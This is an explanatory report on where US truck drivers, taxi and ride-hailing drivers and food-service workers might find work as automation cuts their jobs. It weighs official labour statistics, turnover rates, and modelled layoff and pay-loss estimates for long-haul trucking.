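# Where truck, taxi and food-service workers go when automation reduces their jobs

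## The workers, their jobs and the ways job losses reach them

Truck drivers, taxi and ride-hailing drivers and food-service workers hold about 16 million jobs in the United States, close to a tenth of the total. Machines already do a little of this work. Driverless trucks haul freight on some highways, robotaxis (taxis with no human driver on board) carry riders in several cities, and many restaurants have ordering kiosks in place of a cashier. If machines take over much more of this work, some of these workers will have to find other jobs. Economists disagree about what those jobs would be, what they would pay and whether there would be enough of them.

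Researchers tend to discuss these occupations together because they are large and people can enter them without a degree, but they otherwise differ a great deal. A 50-year-old long-distance trucker paid by the mile, a self-employed Uber driver and a 17-year-old at a burger counter are in quite different positions when they lose work.

### Truck drivers

Heavy-truck drivers held 2,235,100 jobs in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. Most work full time. Median pay was $58,640 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all US workers. That is good pay for a job people usually enter with a high school diploma, a driving course of three to six months and a commercial driver's licence (CDL), which the US requires for driving heavy trucks and buses.

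Long hours are part of the reason truck drivers' annual pay compares well with pay in other manual jobs. Wang, Mack and colleagues report in *Assessing Alternative Occupations for Truck Drivers* that about 80% of truck drivers work more than 40 hours a week. Burks and Monaco (2018) explain in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* that federal rules limit driving time, but drivers in interstate freight have no legal right to time-and-a-half for overtime. Trucking would compare less well on hourly pay.

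Truckers tend to be older than other US workers. Wang and colleagues, relying partly on job-listing sites, put truckers' median age at 46 and their average age at 48. The median for all US workers was 42.2 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. DesignRush, a marketing firm, compiled Bureau counts showing 1,042,000 truck drivers and driver/sales workers aged 55 or over, including 279,000 past 65. That category includes delivery drivers as well as heavy truckers. About half of truckers have a high school education or less, compared with 37% of adult workers.

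Relatively few heavy-truck drivers own their business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the self-employed at 7% of these drivers, while Burks and Monaco cite an older estimate of 10% to 15% for owner-operators, who buy or lease a truck and find their own customers. The rest are employees, often of companies outside the trucking industry. According to the Bureau, only 40% of the jobs are in truck transportation, where median pay was slightly higher, at $60,320 in 2025. Wholesalers, manufacturers and builders employ another quarter. Trucking is therefore divided into for-hire carriage, in which firms carry other people's goods, and private carriage, in which firms carry their own.

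For automation, the most important distinction among truck drivers is between long-haul and short-haul. Long-haul drivers carry freight long distances on highways and are away from home for days or weeks. Short-haul drivers work locally or regionally, with more loading and more customer contact. Developers of driverless trucks have concentrated on highways, so long-haul drivers are roughly the group exposed first, but estimates of their number vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul. Burks and Monaco count only drivers in long-distance truckload freight, in which one customer's goods usually fill the trailer, and find that they make up between a sixth and a quarter of heavy-truck drivers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by Gittleman and Monaco that automation would first affect 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul drivers. The exposed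 group therefore ranges from about a fifth of the occupation to most of it, depending on the definition.

### Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Ride-hailing drivers, such as those on Uber and Lyft, carry passengers who book by app, and are usually self-employed. Official US statistics group them with traditional cab drivers in one occupation. Together they held 204,200 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, who make planned trips for organizations such as transit firms, car dealers, care services and local governments, held another 251,500 jobs.

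Most taxi and ride-hailing drivers (86%) are self-employed. The official wage survey leaves them out, so its median for taxi drivers, $42,100 in May 2025, covers fewer than 30,000 people and is almost useless as a guide to what the typical driver earns. The median for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs was $37,290. Self-employed drivers normally pay for their own fuel and maintenance, and their earnings after expenses depend on how much they drive and how busy the app is.

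The job is easy to enter. Drivers need no formal educational qualifications, although many have finished high school, and company training typically lasts between a day and two weeks. A new ride-hailing driver may learn little beyond how to use the app. Some drivers work part time, often in the evenings and at weekends.

### Food-service workers

Food service is by far the largest of the three groups. Food preparation and serving occupations, including kitchen work, accounted for 13.6 million jobs in May 2024, according to *Food Preparation and Serving Related Occupations*, a reprint of official data on the website Salary by Occupation. Fast-food and counter workers held 3,796,000 jobs that year and earned a median of $14.65 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers*. The Bureau's *Waiters and Waitresses* lists 2,284,400 jobs for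 waiting staff in 2025, with a median wage of $16.94 an hour including tips. The lowest-paid tenth of waiting staff made less than $8.70 an hour, and the highest-paid tenth made more than $31.12.

Kitchen pay is similar, with 2024 median annual pay of $35,760 for cooks and $34,220 for food preparation workers. These figures assume a full-time year, but part-time work is common in restaurants. A fast-food counter worker who earns the median wage and works 25 hours a week makes about $19,000 a year.

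Few of these jobs require any schooling, and new staff learn on the job in a few days to several weeks. Serving occupations employ more 16- to 19-year-olds than any other occupation, and the DesignRush compilation shows that 877,000 waiting staff, 592,000 cooks and 573,000 fast-food and counter workers are under 25. About 2% of people working in hotels and restaurants were self-employed in 2025, compared with 8% in transportation and warehousing, according to the industry tables in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. Women make up 54% of the hotel and restaurant workforce but only about a quarter of the transport workforce.

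### Leaving a job, leaving an occupation, leaving work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines a displaced worker as someone aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished the position or shift. The survey counts only wage and salary workers, and its main figures cover only those who had been in the job for three years or more.

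Absorption here means a displaced worker's entry into other paid work, whatever it pays. A trucker who takes a warehouse job at two-thirds of the old wage has been absorbed. The re-employment rate is the share of displaced workers who hold a job when surveyed. It was 66.1% in January 2026 for people who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years. Those without a job may still be looking for one, or may have made a labour-force exit, meaning that they are not looking, for example because of retirement or disability. Among people displaced from transportation and material-moving occupations, a category that mixes drivers with warehouse labourers, 22.0% were out of the labour force, compared with 15.7% of all workers who had lost long-held jobs.

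Occupational turnover is the share of an occupation's workers who leave it in a year, for another occupation or for no job. People often confuse it with turnover at individual firms. A driver who quits one trucking company for a competitor adds to the company's turnover but not to the occupation's. Long-distance truckload companies complain of very high turnover, yet Burks and Monaco found that truck drivers are slightly more likely to stay in their occupation than some other blue-collar workers are.

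Official projections can provide a rough turnover rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* defines an occupation's openings as its net new jobs plus the workers who leave it, so subtracting net new jobs from openings gives the expected number of leavers.

| Occupation | Jobs at start of projection | Openings a year | Net new jobs a year | Leavers a year | Leavers as share of average employment |
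|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers (2024–34) | 2,235,100 | 237,600 | 8,900 | 228,700 | 10% |
| Taxi, ride-hailing and shuttle drivers, chauffeurs (2025–35) | 455,700 | 55,900 | 4,100 | 51,800 | 11% |
| Fast-food, counter and related serving workers (2024–34) | 5,030,600 | 1,159,600 | 26,800 | 1,132,800 | 22% |
| Waiting staff (2025–35) | 2,284,400 | 423,100 | 4,700 | 418,400 | 18% |

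About one in ten heavy-truck drivers leaves the occupation each year, as do more than one in five counter and related serving workers. These rates are part of a forecast in which employment grows in all four groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 2% rise in employment of waiting staff over the decade, even though it expects kiosks and carryout to reduce the need for them.

The Bureau notes that some departures from a shrinking occupation leave no opening. Attrition is when an employer deliberately reduces its workforce by not replacing people who leave, without layoffs.

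Researchers studying where displaced workers could go use O*NET, the US government's database of the skills, knowledge, abilities and tasks of each occupation. From it they compute skill similarity, a score of how closely two occupations' requirements match. The score depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues looked for alternatives to heavy-truck driving in two ways. Grouping occupations statistically on 220 O*NET descriptors yielded 15 occupations, including mining jobs such as roof bolting. Searching for shared skills, tasks and industries yielded 21, including vehicle repair and work on boats. Only six occupations appeared on both lists. A high similarity score also doesn't show whether an employer would hire the driver or whether the driver would want the job.

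### How a fall in demand arrives

A freight company that moves some of its highway loads to driverless trucks can lay drivers off, and those drivers are then officially displaced. It can also stop hiring and let its workforce shrink through retirements and resignations. In that case nobody on the payroll loses a job, but some people who would otherwise have become truck drivers do not, and they may never know that automation affected them. A milder effect is lower pay. Trucking firms usually pay by the mile, so a driver who is kept on with fewer loads earns less in what is officially the same job. Owner-operators are more exposed because they still have to make payments on their trucks when the loads stop.

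When robotaxis take some of the trips, ride-hailing drivers lose income rather than a position. They can still log on, but requests come less often and they spend more of the shift waiting unpaid. Their income falls by a larger percentage than their trips because some of their costs are fixed. In an invented example, a driver collects $200 in a day, pays $30 towards insurance and the car loan, and spends another $30 on fuel and wear, which leaves $140. With a quarter fewer trips, the driver collects $150 and spends $22.50 on fuel and wear, but still pays the fixed $30, which leaves $97.50, or about 30% less. Every driver in the city may lose something like this before any of them quits, and those who quit leave one at a time, for another job or for none.

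Restaurants mostly adjust through the hours they schedule. If a fast-food outlet has 20 counter staff working 25 hours a week each, and new kiosks remove a tenth of the work, the manager has 50 fewer hours a week to assign. The manager could dismiss two people, cut everyone's week by two and a half hours, or wait for staff to leave. At the turnover rate above, about four of the 20 will leave the occupation within a year, and others will move to other restaurants. Waiting avoids dismissals, but a teenager who applies the following summer finds no vacancy.

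Layoff counts miss most of this. The displacement survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up 86% of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and teenagers, whom restaurants employ in large numbers. Its headline total of 3.3 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025 excludes another 4.1 million who had held their jobs for less than three years. In occupations with turnover of around 20% a year, many workers will fall into that excluded group. Displacement also doesn't include reduced hours, lower mileage, longer waits between fares, or jobs that employers never advertised.

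The counts also include job losses that automation did not cause. Workers can have too little work because of a recession, a lost contract or a machine, and the official categories do not separate these causes, so a rise in displaced drivers is not by itself evidence of automation. Assessing how automation affects these occupations requires data on hours, earnings, hiring and recorded moves between occupations, as well as layoffs.

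There are broadly three predictions about where the workers will go. One is that ordinary turnover and similar jobs will absorb most of them. Another is that they will find work, but for lower pay. The most pessimistic is that the occupations expected to take them in will not have enough jobs for them all.

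## The case that turnover and nearby jobs will absorb most drivers

People who expect other work to absorb most truck drivers generally accept that driverless trucks will spread, but expect this to happen gradually. Driverless trucks can take over only part of the work soon, and trucking firms replace their vehicles over many years. About one driver in ten already leaves the occupation each year, so a firm that needs fewer drivers can cut its hiring before it lays anyone off. Long-haul drivers who do lose their jobs can apply for local trucking work with the same licence.

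### Why long-haul drivers are the exposed group

Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argued in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that press forecasts of millions of lost trucking jobs were too high, for three reasons. First, people misread the occupational categories in federal statistics and so overstate the number of truck drivers. Second, drivers do a good deal besides driving. Third, technology and US regulation make long-haul trucking much easier to automate than short-haul, where most of the jobs are.

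In *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, Gittleman and Monaco (2019) described the work truckers do besides driving, such as checking their vehicles, securing cargo, keeping logs and dealing with customers. They thought many of these tasks were nowhere near being automated.

This argument is better evidence that the tasks will remain than that drivers will keep doing them. Somebody has to secure the load, but at a depot, a loader who doesn't travel with the truck could do it. The argument is more convincing for local drivers, who may load, unload and talk to customers several times a day, than for long-haul drivers, who do so only at the two ends of a long trip.

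Monaco could not tell Fleet Owner, a trade magazine, exactly how many of the 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul drivers would lose their jobs. The sociologist Steve Viscelli put the number at risk slightly lower, at 294,000, in his 2018 report *Driverless?*. He also expected automation to create some local driving jobs. If driverless trucks stop at transfer hubs, sites near the highway where human drivers pick up the trailers, every highway trip needs a local driver at each end. Cheaper highway freight would mean more of those local trips.

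Under either estimate, long-haul drivers could still lose their jobs. In a passage in Boing Boing's *Vast majority of truck-driving jobs are not under threat from automation* (2019), Gittleman and Monaco wrote that trucks able to drive themselves on suitable roads "will inevitably displace drivers", but would come nowhere near eliminating the need for all drivers.

### A model of the layoffs

In *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many long-haul drivers employers would lay off. They did the research for the US Department of Transportation, which sent Congress a report on the workforce effects of driverless trucks and buses the same month. According to the department's later slide presentation, *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), the idea came from work on that report,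 when the researchers noticed several forecasts of job losses but little analysis of the economic gains. Taylor and Waschik (2022) updated the calculation in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*. The figures below come from the 2021 version unless dated 2022.

The researchers first estimated how many drivers do long-haul work. For-hire carriers employed 880,710 of the 1,800,310 heavy-truck drivers in 2017, and the researchers assigned the rest to in-house trucking, their term for private carriage. Using the share of trucks that ranged more than 200 miles, they classified 51.52% of the for-hire drivers and 8.13% of the in-house drivers as long-haul. By this estimate, about 528,500 drivers are at risk, 453,773 of them for-hire and 74,718 in-house. This total is well above the estimates by Monaco and Viscelli. It relies on a 2002 vehicle survey, so the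 split between long-haul and short-haul may have changed since.

No one knows how quickly firms will buy driverless trucks, so Waschik and colleagues compared three adoption paths. Ten years after the trucks become available, they account for 75% of new long-haul truck purchases on the fast path, 48% on the medium path and 19% on the slow one. The researchers describe the fast path as very optimistic.

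The driverless share of the fleet grows more slowly than the driverless share of purchases, because a long-haul tractor lasts about nine years and firms replace only roughly a ninth of their tractors each year. After ten years, just over 41% of the long-haul fleet is driverless on the fast path and 25% on the medium path. The researchers also set an upper limit of 81.4%, because they expected some loads, such as hazardous materials, valuable goods and cross-border freight, to still travel with a human on board.

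They then fed the costs and savings into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for the whole economy in which prices, wages and output adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Driverless trucks save on wages and fuel and can run for more hours a day, but each is assumed to cost $100,000 more at first and $50,000 more later. On the fast path, cheaper freight raises for-hire trucking output by about 4% over 30 years. For-hire trucking employment still falls by 20% to 25% across the three paths, but total US employment is slightly higher than it would otherwise be, by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year.

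To get from there to layoffs, the researchers used a simple formula:

New hiring = employment this year − employment last year + (turnover rate × employment last year)

The calculation uses a turnover rate of 10.5% a year, which Groshen, Helper and colleagues took from official projections in 2018. The latest projections imply a similar rate of 10%. Firms keep recruiting as long as more drivers leave than jobs disappear, so they have to lay drivers off only when long-haul employment falls by more than 10.5% in a single year.

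On the slow and medium paths, there are no layoffs in 30 years. On the fast path, layoffs last for five years, starting in year 10, and peak at about 11,000 in year 11. Waschik and colleagues put this peak at 1.7% of the long-haul workforce, but they divide by the number of drivers there would have been without automation. Driverless trucks would have replaced perhaps 40% to 50% of those drivers by year 11, so the layoffs would be closer to 3% of the people still driving.

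The two versions of the calculation differ in several ways:

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul drivers at risk | 528,491 (in 2017) | 539,219 (in 2018) |
| Adoption after ten years (fast, medium, slow) | 75%, 48%, 19% of new trucks | 95%, 60%, 30% of firms |
| Upper limit on driverless trucks | 81.4% | 80% |
| Peak layoffs on the fast path | About 11,000, in year 11 | Almost 10,000 a year, in 2033 and 2034 |
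| Rise in for-hire trucking output after 30 years, fast path | About 4% | Over 8% |

The later version has fewer layoffs even though adoption is faster. This may be partly because trucking grows more in it, which would keep more drivers in work. Some of that growth comes at the expense of the railways, whose output is 10.5% lower by 2050, so lost rail jobs may offset some of the trucking jobs saved.

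Short-haul trucking is the nearby job for laid-off drivers. Waschik and colleagues applied the same 10.5% turnover rate to short-haul drivers and estimated that about 133,500 leave each year, roughly 12 times the number of layoffs in the worst year. They concluded that long-haul drivers should be able to move into short-haul work and that layoffs should not be a significant concern.

### What the turnover rate implies

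Firms can cut jobs without layoffs if at least as many drivers leave as jobs disappear. Suppose there are 528,500 long-haul drivers, about 55,500 of them leave in a year, and the amount of freight stays the same. If firms need 8% fewer drivers, 42,300 jobs disappear, and firms still have to recruit about 13,200 people to replace the other leavers. If firms need 15% fewer drivers, 79,300 jobs disappear, so even if firms replace none of the leavers, they have to lay off about 24,000 people.

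A workforce that loses 10.5% of its workers each year to attrition, with no replacements, shrinks by 43% in five years and by two-thirds in ten. At that rate, firms could in principle eliminate 81.4% of long-haul jobs in a little over 15 years without laying anyone off.

In practice, firms would be unlikely to manage it so smoothly, because fewer drivers leave each year as the workforce shrinks. Once half of the 528,500 drivers have gone, only about 27,700 of the rest leave each year. If firms then cut another 42,300 jobs in a year, they have to lay off about 14,500 people, although the same cut caused no layoffs at the start. This helps explain why layoffs on the fast path come about a decade after the first driverless trucks, so ten years without layoffs would be weak evidence that none will follow.

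When firms cut 8% of the jobs through attrition, they hire 42,300 fewer people than they otherwise would, and those would-be drivers have to look for work elsewhere. The 55,500 drivers who leave would have left anyway, so they put no extra pressure on the rest of the job market.

Hiring fewer drivers still has a real advantage over layoffs, because someone choosing a first job or thinking of leaving a warehouse to drive a truck has usually invested less in trucking than a driver with 20 years of experience. But the benefit is smaller than "no layoffs" suggests. By year 30 in the model, long-haul firms hire about 20,000 drivers a year on the fast path, compared with more than 110,000 without automation, so about 90,000 people a year have to find different work.

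### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Waschik and colleagues tested their result by halving economic growth, from 2.4% to 1.2% a year, along with the growth in truck mileage. Peak layoffs rose only from about 11,300 to 12,300. But they kept turnover at 10.5%, and turnover probably matters more than growth. People tend to stay in their jobs when other jobs are scarce, so a weak economy would probably reduce departures as well as freight.

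Using the same 528,500 drivers, the effect of lower turnover on a single year's layoffs looks like this:

| Annual turnover | Drivers who leave | Layoffs if firms need 8% fewer drivers | Layoffs if firms need 15% fewer drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 55,500 | None | 23,800 |
| 7% | 37,000 | 5,300 | 42,300 |
| 5% | 26,400 | 15,900 | 52,800 |

In the worst year of the fast path, when perhaps 350,000 long-haul drivers would remain, each percentage-point drop in the turnover rate would add about 3,500 layoffs. A fall from 10.5% to 8.5% would raise peak layoffs from about 11,000 to 18,000. That is still small for a country with more than two million heavy-truck drivers, but the change is much bigger than the one the researchers found when they halved growth.

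A weak freight market is a realistic worry. In its slides, the Department of Transportation refers to a "Great Freight Recession" and cites a report that more trucking firms left the market than entered it in the third quarter of 2025. The department ends the slides by asking what the slump means for the automation of long-haul trucking, but doesn't answer the question.

The 10.5% figure might also be too low. It doesn't count long-haul drivers who switch to local routes, so the share leaving long-haul work is probably higher. Truckers are older than most workers, and retirements depend less than job changes do on whether other employers are hiring. Some drivers may also leave early, and some people may never start driving, because they expect automation to end the job. If enough did, firms could run short of drivers before they had the automated trucks to replace them.

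High turnover at individual companies also makes it easier to cut jobs through attrition. The 10.5% rate is an average for the occupation, while companies will automate at different times. If a carrier converts half its fleet in two years, retirements at other firms won't reduce its own workforce. But long-distance truckload carriers already lose drivers to competitors at a very high rate, so many of them could shrink quickly by not replacing drivers who leave, as long as their competitors were still hiring.

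#### Whether short-haul firms have room

Waschik and colleagues compare 11,000 laid-off drivers with 133,500 short-haul departures, which suggests that finding a job would be easy, but the comparison leaves out the other people who will want those jobs. In year 11, long-haul firms would normally have hired about 80,000 new drivers, but on the fast path they hire none. If many of the people they would have hired apply to short-haul firms instead, the laid-off drivers will compete with them as well as with the usual applicants. Experience would help the laid-off drivers, but other applicants would then miss out on those jobs.

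The model can't show who gets the jobs, because it treats the United States as a single labour market and doesn't distinguish low-skilled from high-skilled work. In effect, anyone can fill a vacancy anywhere. The model also can't show whether a former long-haul driver would earn as much on a local route.

The increase in total employment is also weaker evidence for absorption than it looks. Waschik and colleagues fix the supply of labour using outside forecasts of population and participation. When investment in driverless trucks raises demand for workers, wages in the model rise until supply and demand balance, so employment moves back towards its normal level by design. The model can show that cheaper freight makes the economy somewhat larger, but not that a laid-off 58-year-old trucker will get one of the extra jobs.

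Short-haul trucking may also be automated. The earliest of the three driverless milestones in the Department of Transportation's slides is a short delivery route that Gatik ran for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2021. The route was 7.4 miles long and is described in the slides as "fully autonomous". A fixed trip between the same two sites is much simpler than general local delivery, and one route doesn't disprove Gittleman and Monaco's argument that long-haul is easier to automate. But firms could automate the most repetitive local routes at the same time as highway driving, which would leave fewer openings for displaced long-haul drivers.

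But the researchers left out the local jobs that Viscelli expects transfer hubs to create, because they had no good estimate of how many there would be. Counting those jobs would make short-haul trucking look better able to absorb long-haul drivers.

#### How fast the fleet could change

The nine-year life of a truck is important in slowing job losses, but it may slow them less than expected because carriers can replace trucks before they wear out. Short-haul operators keep their tractors for as long as 15 years, so a long-haul carrier could sell one of them a five-year-old truck and buy a driverless replacement. Many carriers would have good reason to do this if driverless trucks saved enough on wages.

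Counting trucks may also understate the number of jobs affected. Waschik and colleagues assume that the need for drivers falls in proportion to the driverless share of the fleet. But a truck that doesn't stop for a driver's rest breaks can haul more in a day. If each driverless truck hauled one and a half times as much as an ordinary one, driverless trucks making up 41% of the fleet would carry about half of the freight.

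The cost of the technology could fall faster than the researchers allowed for. According to the slides, the price of lidar for passenger cars, the laser sensor that many self-driving vehicles use, fell from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500 in 2025. Truck systems need more than a car's lidar, so their cost would fall by a smaller proportion. Still, by the slides' own account, the analysis reflects an understanding of the technology that was five or six years old by 2025.

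The upper limit on driverless trucks is also uncertain. Taylor and Waschik explain that it comes from a McKinsey Global Institute estimate of how much of heavy-truck drivers' working time machines could take over, but they use it as the share of trucks that could run with nobody on board. If a fifth of the work on every trip needs a human, firms must either keep a person on every truck or give that work to somebody at the depot. The first choice would save far more driving jobs than the model predicts, and the second would save fewer.

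The researchers left out self-employed drivers because they could not identify owner-operators in their industry data. In effect, they assume that automation doesn't affect these drivers. Attrition offers owner-operators little protection, since they have no employer who could avoid layoffs by hiring less. They would face cheaper competition for the same loads.

The central calculation holds despite these objections. Mass layoffs would occur only if employers eliminated long-haul jobs much faster than 10% a year for several years. The medium path stays below the threshold, and even the fast path exceeds it only briefly. The conclusion is fairly secure if automation is gradual, but it weakens quickly if automation speeds up while drivers are reluctant to quit.

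### Older forecasts and the trucks now on the road

Earlier forecasts of job losses were higher, mostly because they covered more jobs or assumed faster change. Groshen, Helper and colleagues, whose turnover rate the federal researchers used, published *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* in 2018. According to Waschik and colleagues, it forecast a loss of 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years. The forecast covered driving jobs in general and assumed that full automation would eliminate 60% to 65% of heavy-truck driving jobs.

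Spread evenly, those losses come to between 43,000 and 77,000 jobs a year. Groshen and colleagues expected them to raise US unemployment by only about 0.1 percentage points for several years, and to reduce the share of people in the labour force by about the same amount. So even under this larger forecast, most affected workers would eventually find other jobs, though some would give up work.

In *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, projected that Europe and the United States would together need 6.4 million truck drivers by 2030 if there were no driverless trucks. It expected fewer than 5.6 million to be available. On that forecast, automation would at first help fill a shortage of at least 800,000 drivers.

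But the Forum estimated that quick deployment would make 3.4 to 4.4 million of the jobs redundant by 2030, leaving work for only two to three million drivers. Even after allowing for people who would avoid trucking because they saw automation coming, the Forum found that more than two million drivers could lose their jobs in some scenarios. It thought many of them would risk long spells of unemployment, because they had relatively little education and because automation might also reduce jobs in other industries.

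The Forum allowed for retirements and fewer new drivers, as the attrition argument does. It reached a different answer because in its quick scenarios more than half of all truck-driving jobs disappear within 13 years of publication, faster than drivers would ordinarily leave the occupation.

Those scenarios now look far too fast for 2030. The Forum had suggested that driverless trucks could be a regular presence on many roads by 2027. In May 2025, Aurora, a US developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver on board. A few months earlier, another company, Kodiak, had begun driverless deliveries on private roads in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, carrying sand for oil and gas drilling. Aurora aimed to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026.

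Waschik and colleagues put the US long-haul fleet at about 587,000 trucks. If firms replace a ninth of that fleet each year, they buy about 65,000 long-haul trucks annually, and Aurora's 200 would be 0.3% of those purchases. Even if each Aurora truck replaced two drivers by running day and night, the 200 trucks would replace 400 people. At a turnover rate of 10.5%, that many long-haul drivers leave the occupation every three days.

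The early numbers are a poor guide to the pace in the 2030s, since new technologies often spread slowly at first. If Aurora's launch in 2025 counts as year 1, the fast path would require driverless trucks' share of new long-haul purchases to rise from well under 1% to about 75% by the mid-2030s. The first layoffs in the model would come at about the same time.

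## The case that displaced workers will find jobs that pay less

Even if local trucking has room for most laid-off long-haul drivers, the new jobs may pay less than the old ones. Some researchers think this is the most likely result of automation. They base this view on pay differences between kinds of trucking and on decades of records on people who lost jobs for other reasons.

### The trucking jobs at risk

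The estimate of 294,000 jobs at risk in Viscelli's *Driverless?* (2018) covers only large firms' jobs that consist mostly of uninterrupted highway driving. Nobody collects official figures for these jobs, so for most of them Viscelli divided the biggest carriers' revenue by the revenue that one driver typically brings in. Carriers hauling full loads in box trailers, known as dry vans, took in $30.5 billion, and one driver typically brings in about $174,000, which implies about 175,000 drivers.

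| Type of long-distance work | Jobs at risk | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full truckload, dry van | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Full truckload, refrigerated | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload linehaul | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcel linehaul | 32,000 | $59,660 |

Less-than-truckload carriers combine several customers' shipments in one trailer, and linehaul drivers move those trailers between the carrier's terminals. The pay figures date from 2014 to 2017, so they are more useful for comparing the jobs with each other than for estimating what they pay today.

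The linehaul job counts are rougher than the truckload ones. Viscelli assumed that 40% of less-than-truckload drivers do linehaul work, but reported that the share at some firms is only 20% to 25%. If it were 25% everywhere, about 32,000 of these jobs would be at risk instead of 51,000. The parcel figure is a count of tractors, some of which may only make short trips to airports.

The 83,000 linehaul jobs are among the best in trucking. Many of the drivers belong to unions, and less-than-truckload carriers lose about 7% of their drivers a year, compared with 95% at large truckload carriers. But Viscelli expected the truckload jobs to disappear first. In the fastest timeline he considered realistic, a few truckload fleets start using driverless trucks between hubs within three to seven years, while less-than-truckload carriers begin to adopt them for linehaul only after ten to fifteen. Many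 of today's linehaul drivers will have retired by then, so some of the largest pay losses would fall on the people who would have replaced them.

Losing truckload jobs could also make it harder for drivers to reach better-paying ones. Large truckload carriers train many of the industry's beginners. At one carrier, 90% of the drivers hired were inexperienced, and the carrier had trained 73% of them itself. After a year on the road, drivers can apply to employers that pay more. If driverless trucks take over truckload work, new drivers will need another way to get that experience.

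### What the new local jobs might pay

Viscelli thought that online shopping and cheaper freight could create more local driving jobs than automation eliminated, including at least 100,000 at transfer hubs, but he was concerned about their pay. Delivery drivers earned an average of $35,610 a year. Drivers who haul containers to and from seaports earned about $35,000 as employees and $28,783 as independent contractors.

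A dry-van truckload driver who switched to delivery work would take a 24% pay cut, and one who became a port contractor would take a 38% cut. A less-than-truckload linehaul driver who switched to delivery work would lose almost half their pay.

Viscelli used port drivers as a guide to hub work because both jobs involve moving trailers or containers a short distance between a terminal and a customer. The trucks don't have to be reliable enough for long trips, so a driver can start with a cheap old one, which makes the work easy to enter and keeps rates low. More than 80% of port drivers in the surveys he reviewed were contractors, who weren't paid for long waits. He also expected apps to let local drivers choose from available loads, which would increase competition between them.

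More people might also want the work. More than 10 million Americans hold a commercial driver's license, but only about 3 million trucks on the road require one. Viscelli thought some of the many drivers who had quit trucking might come back if they could drive trucks remotely from an office and go home at night. Hub jobs could draw them back for the same reason. Laid-off long-haul drivers would then compete with former truckers as well as with each other.

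The comparison with ports is plausible, but hub jobs could be better. Less-than-truckload carriers already employ local drivers to collect and deliver freight, and those drivers earned only about $9,600, or 14%, less than their linehaul colleagues. Much depends on whether the companies running driverless trucks employ their local drivers or contract the work out.

Viscelli also described human-led platoons, which would keep some well-paid highway jobs. In a platoon, one driver leads a line of driverless trucks and deals with breakdowns and bad weather. Viscelli considered this better for workers and technically easier than running trucks with nobody on board, but Silicon Valley developers had not made it a major focus.

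### How much work transfer hubs would replace

Shipment data suggest that new local jobs at the hubs would not outnumber the highway jobs lost to driverless trucks, although some companies developing the trucks have predicted a net gain in jobs from new local work. Up to 94% of long-haul drivers' hours are spent on the highway part of the trip, according to calculations from the US government's 2017 Commodity Flow Survey, a large sample of freight shipments. If driverless trucks operated only in the southern states where companies were testing them, they would affect about 10% of long-haul drivers' hours.

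Extra demand for freight would not make up for the lost hours of work. If automation eliminates 94 of every 100 hours and freight volume then grows by half, the six remaining hours become nine.

However, the 94% figure overstates how much work would disappear. It counts drivers' compulsory ten-hour rests on long trips as highway hours and leaves out time spent loading, unloading and waiting. In Viscelli's example, a 500-mile load takes about nine hours of highway driving and six to eight hours of local driving, loading and waiting, so local work makes up 40% to 47% of the driver's working time. If all 294,000 jobs followed this pattern, the hubs would need roughly 118,000 to 138,000 local drivers to move the same freight, which is consistent with Viscelli's projection of at least 100,000.

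Jobs at hubs would therefore make up for fewer than half of the highway jobs lost. The other new jobs would have to come mostly from delivery and other local freight. Much of the growth in those jobs would probably happen anyway as people buy more online, so it is a reason to expect displaced drivers to find work, but not really a benefit of driverless trucks.

The same 500-mile load also shows why hub work could pay badly. Trucking firms usually pay by the mile, and about 450 of the miles are on the highway, which leaves about 50 for the local drivers at the two ends. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents a mile, a long-haul driver would earn $250 for 15 hours of work, or about $17 an hour. The local drivers would share $25 for six hours, or about $4 an hour. Few people would accept that, so firms would have to pay by the hour, by the load or at a much higher rate per mile. Drivers' earnings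 will depend on whether the new rate covers their waiting time.

### What displaced workers earn in their next job

In January 2026, 66.1% of people who had lost long-held jobs were working again, but many for less pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), about 49% of those who had moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. More than a quarter earned at least 20% less.

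The 2024 result was unusually good. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the share earning at least their old pay was 43% in January 2004 and 55% in January 2008. Still, the share fell between 2024 and 2026 without a recession. US unemployment was 4.1% in August 2026 and had changed little over the year, according to the Bureau's *Employment Situation* (2026).

The 49% figure covers only displaced workers who had found another full-time job as an employee and reported their old pay. It leaves out those who were still unemployed, had stopped looking, or had gone into part-time work or self-employment. Of the 3.3 million people who had lost long-held jobs, about 656,000, or a fifth, were known to be in a new full-time job at the same pay or better.

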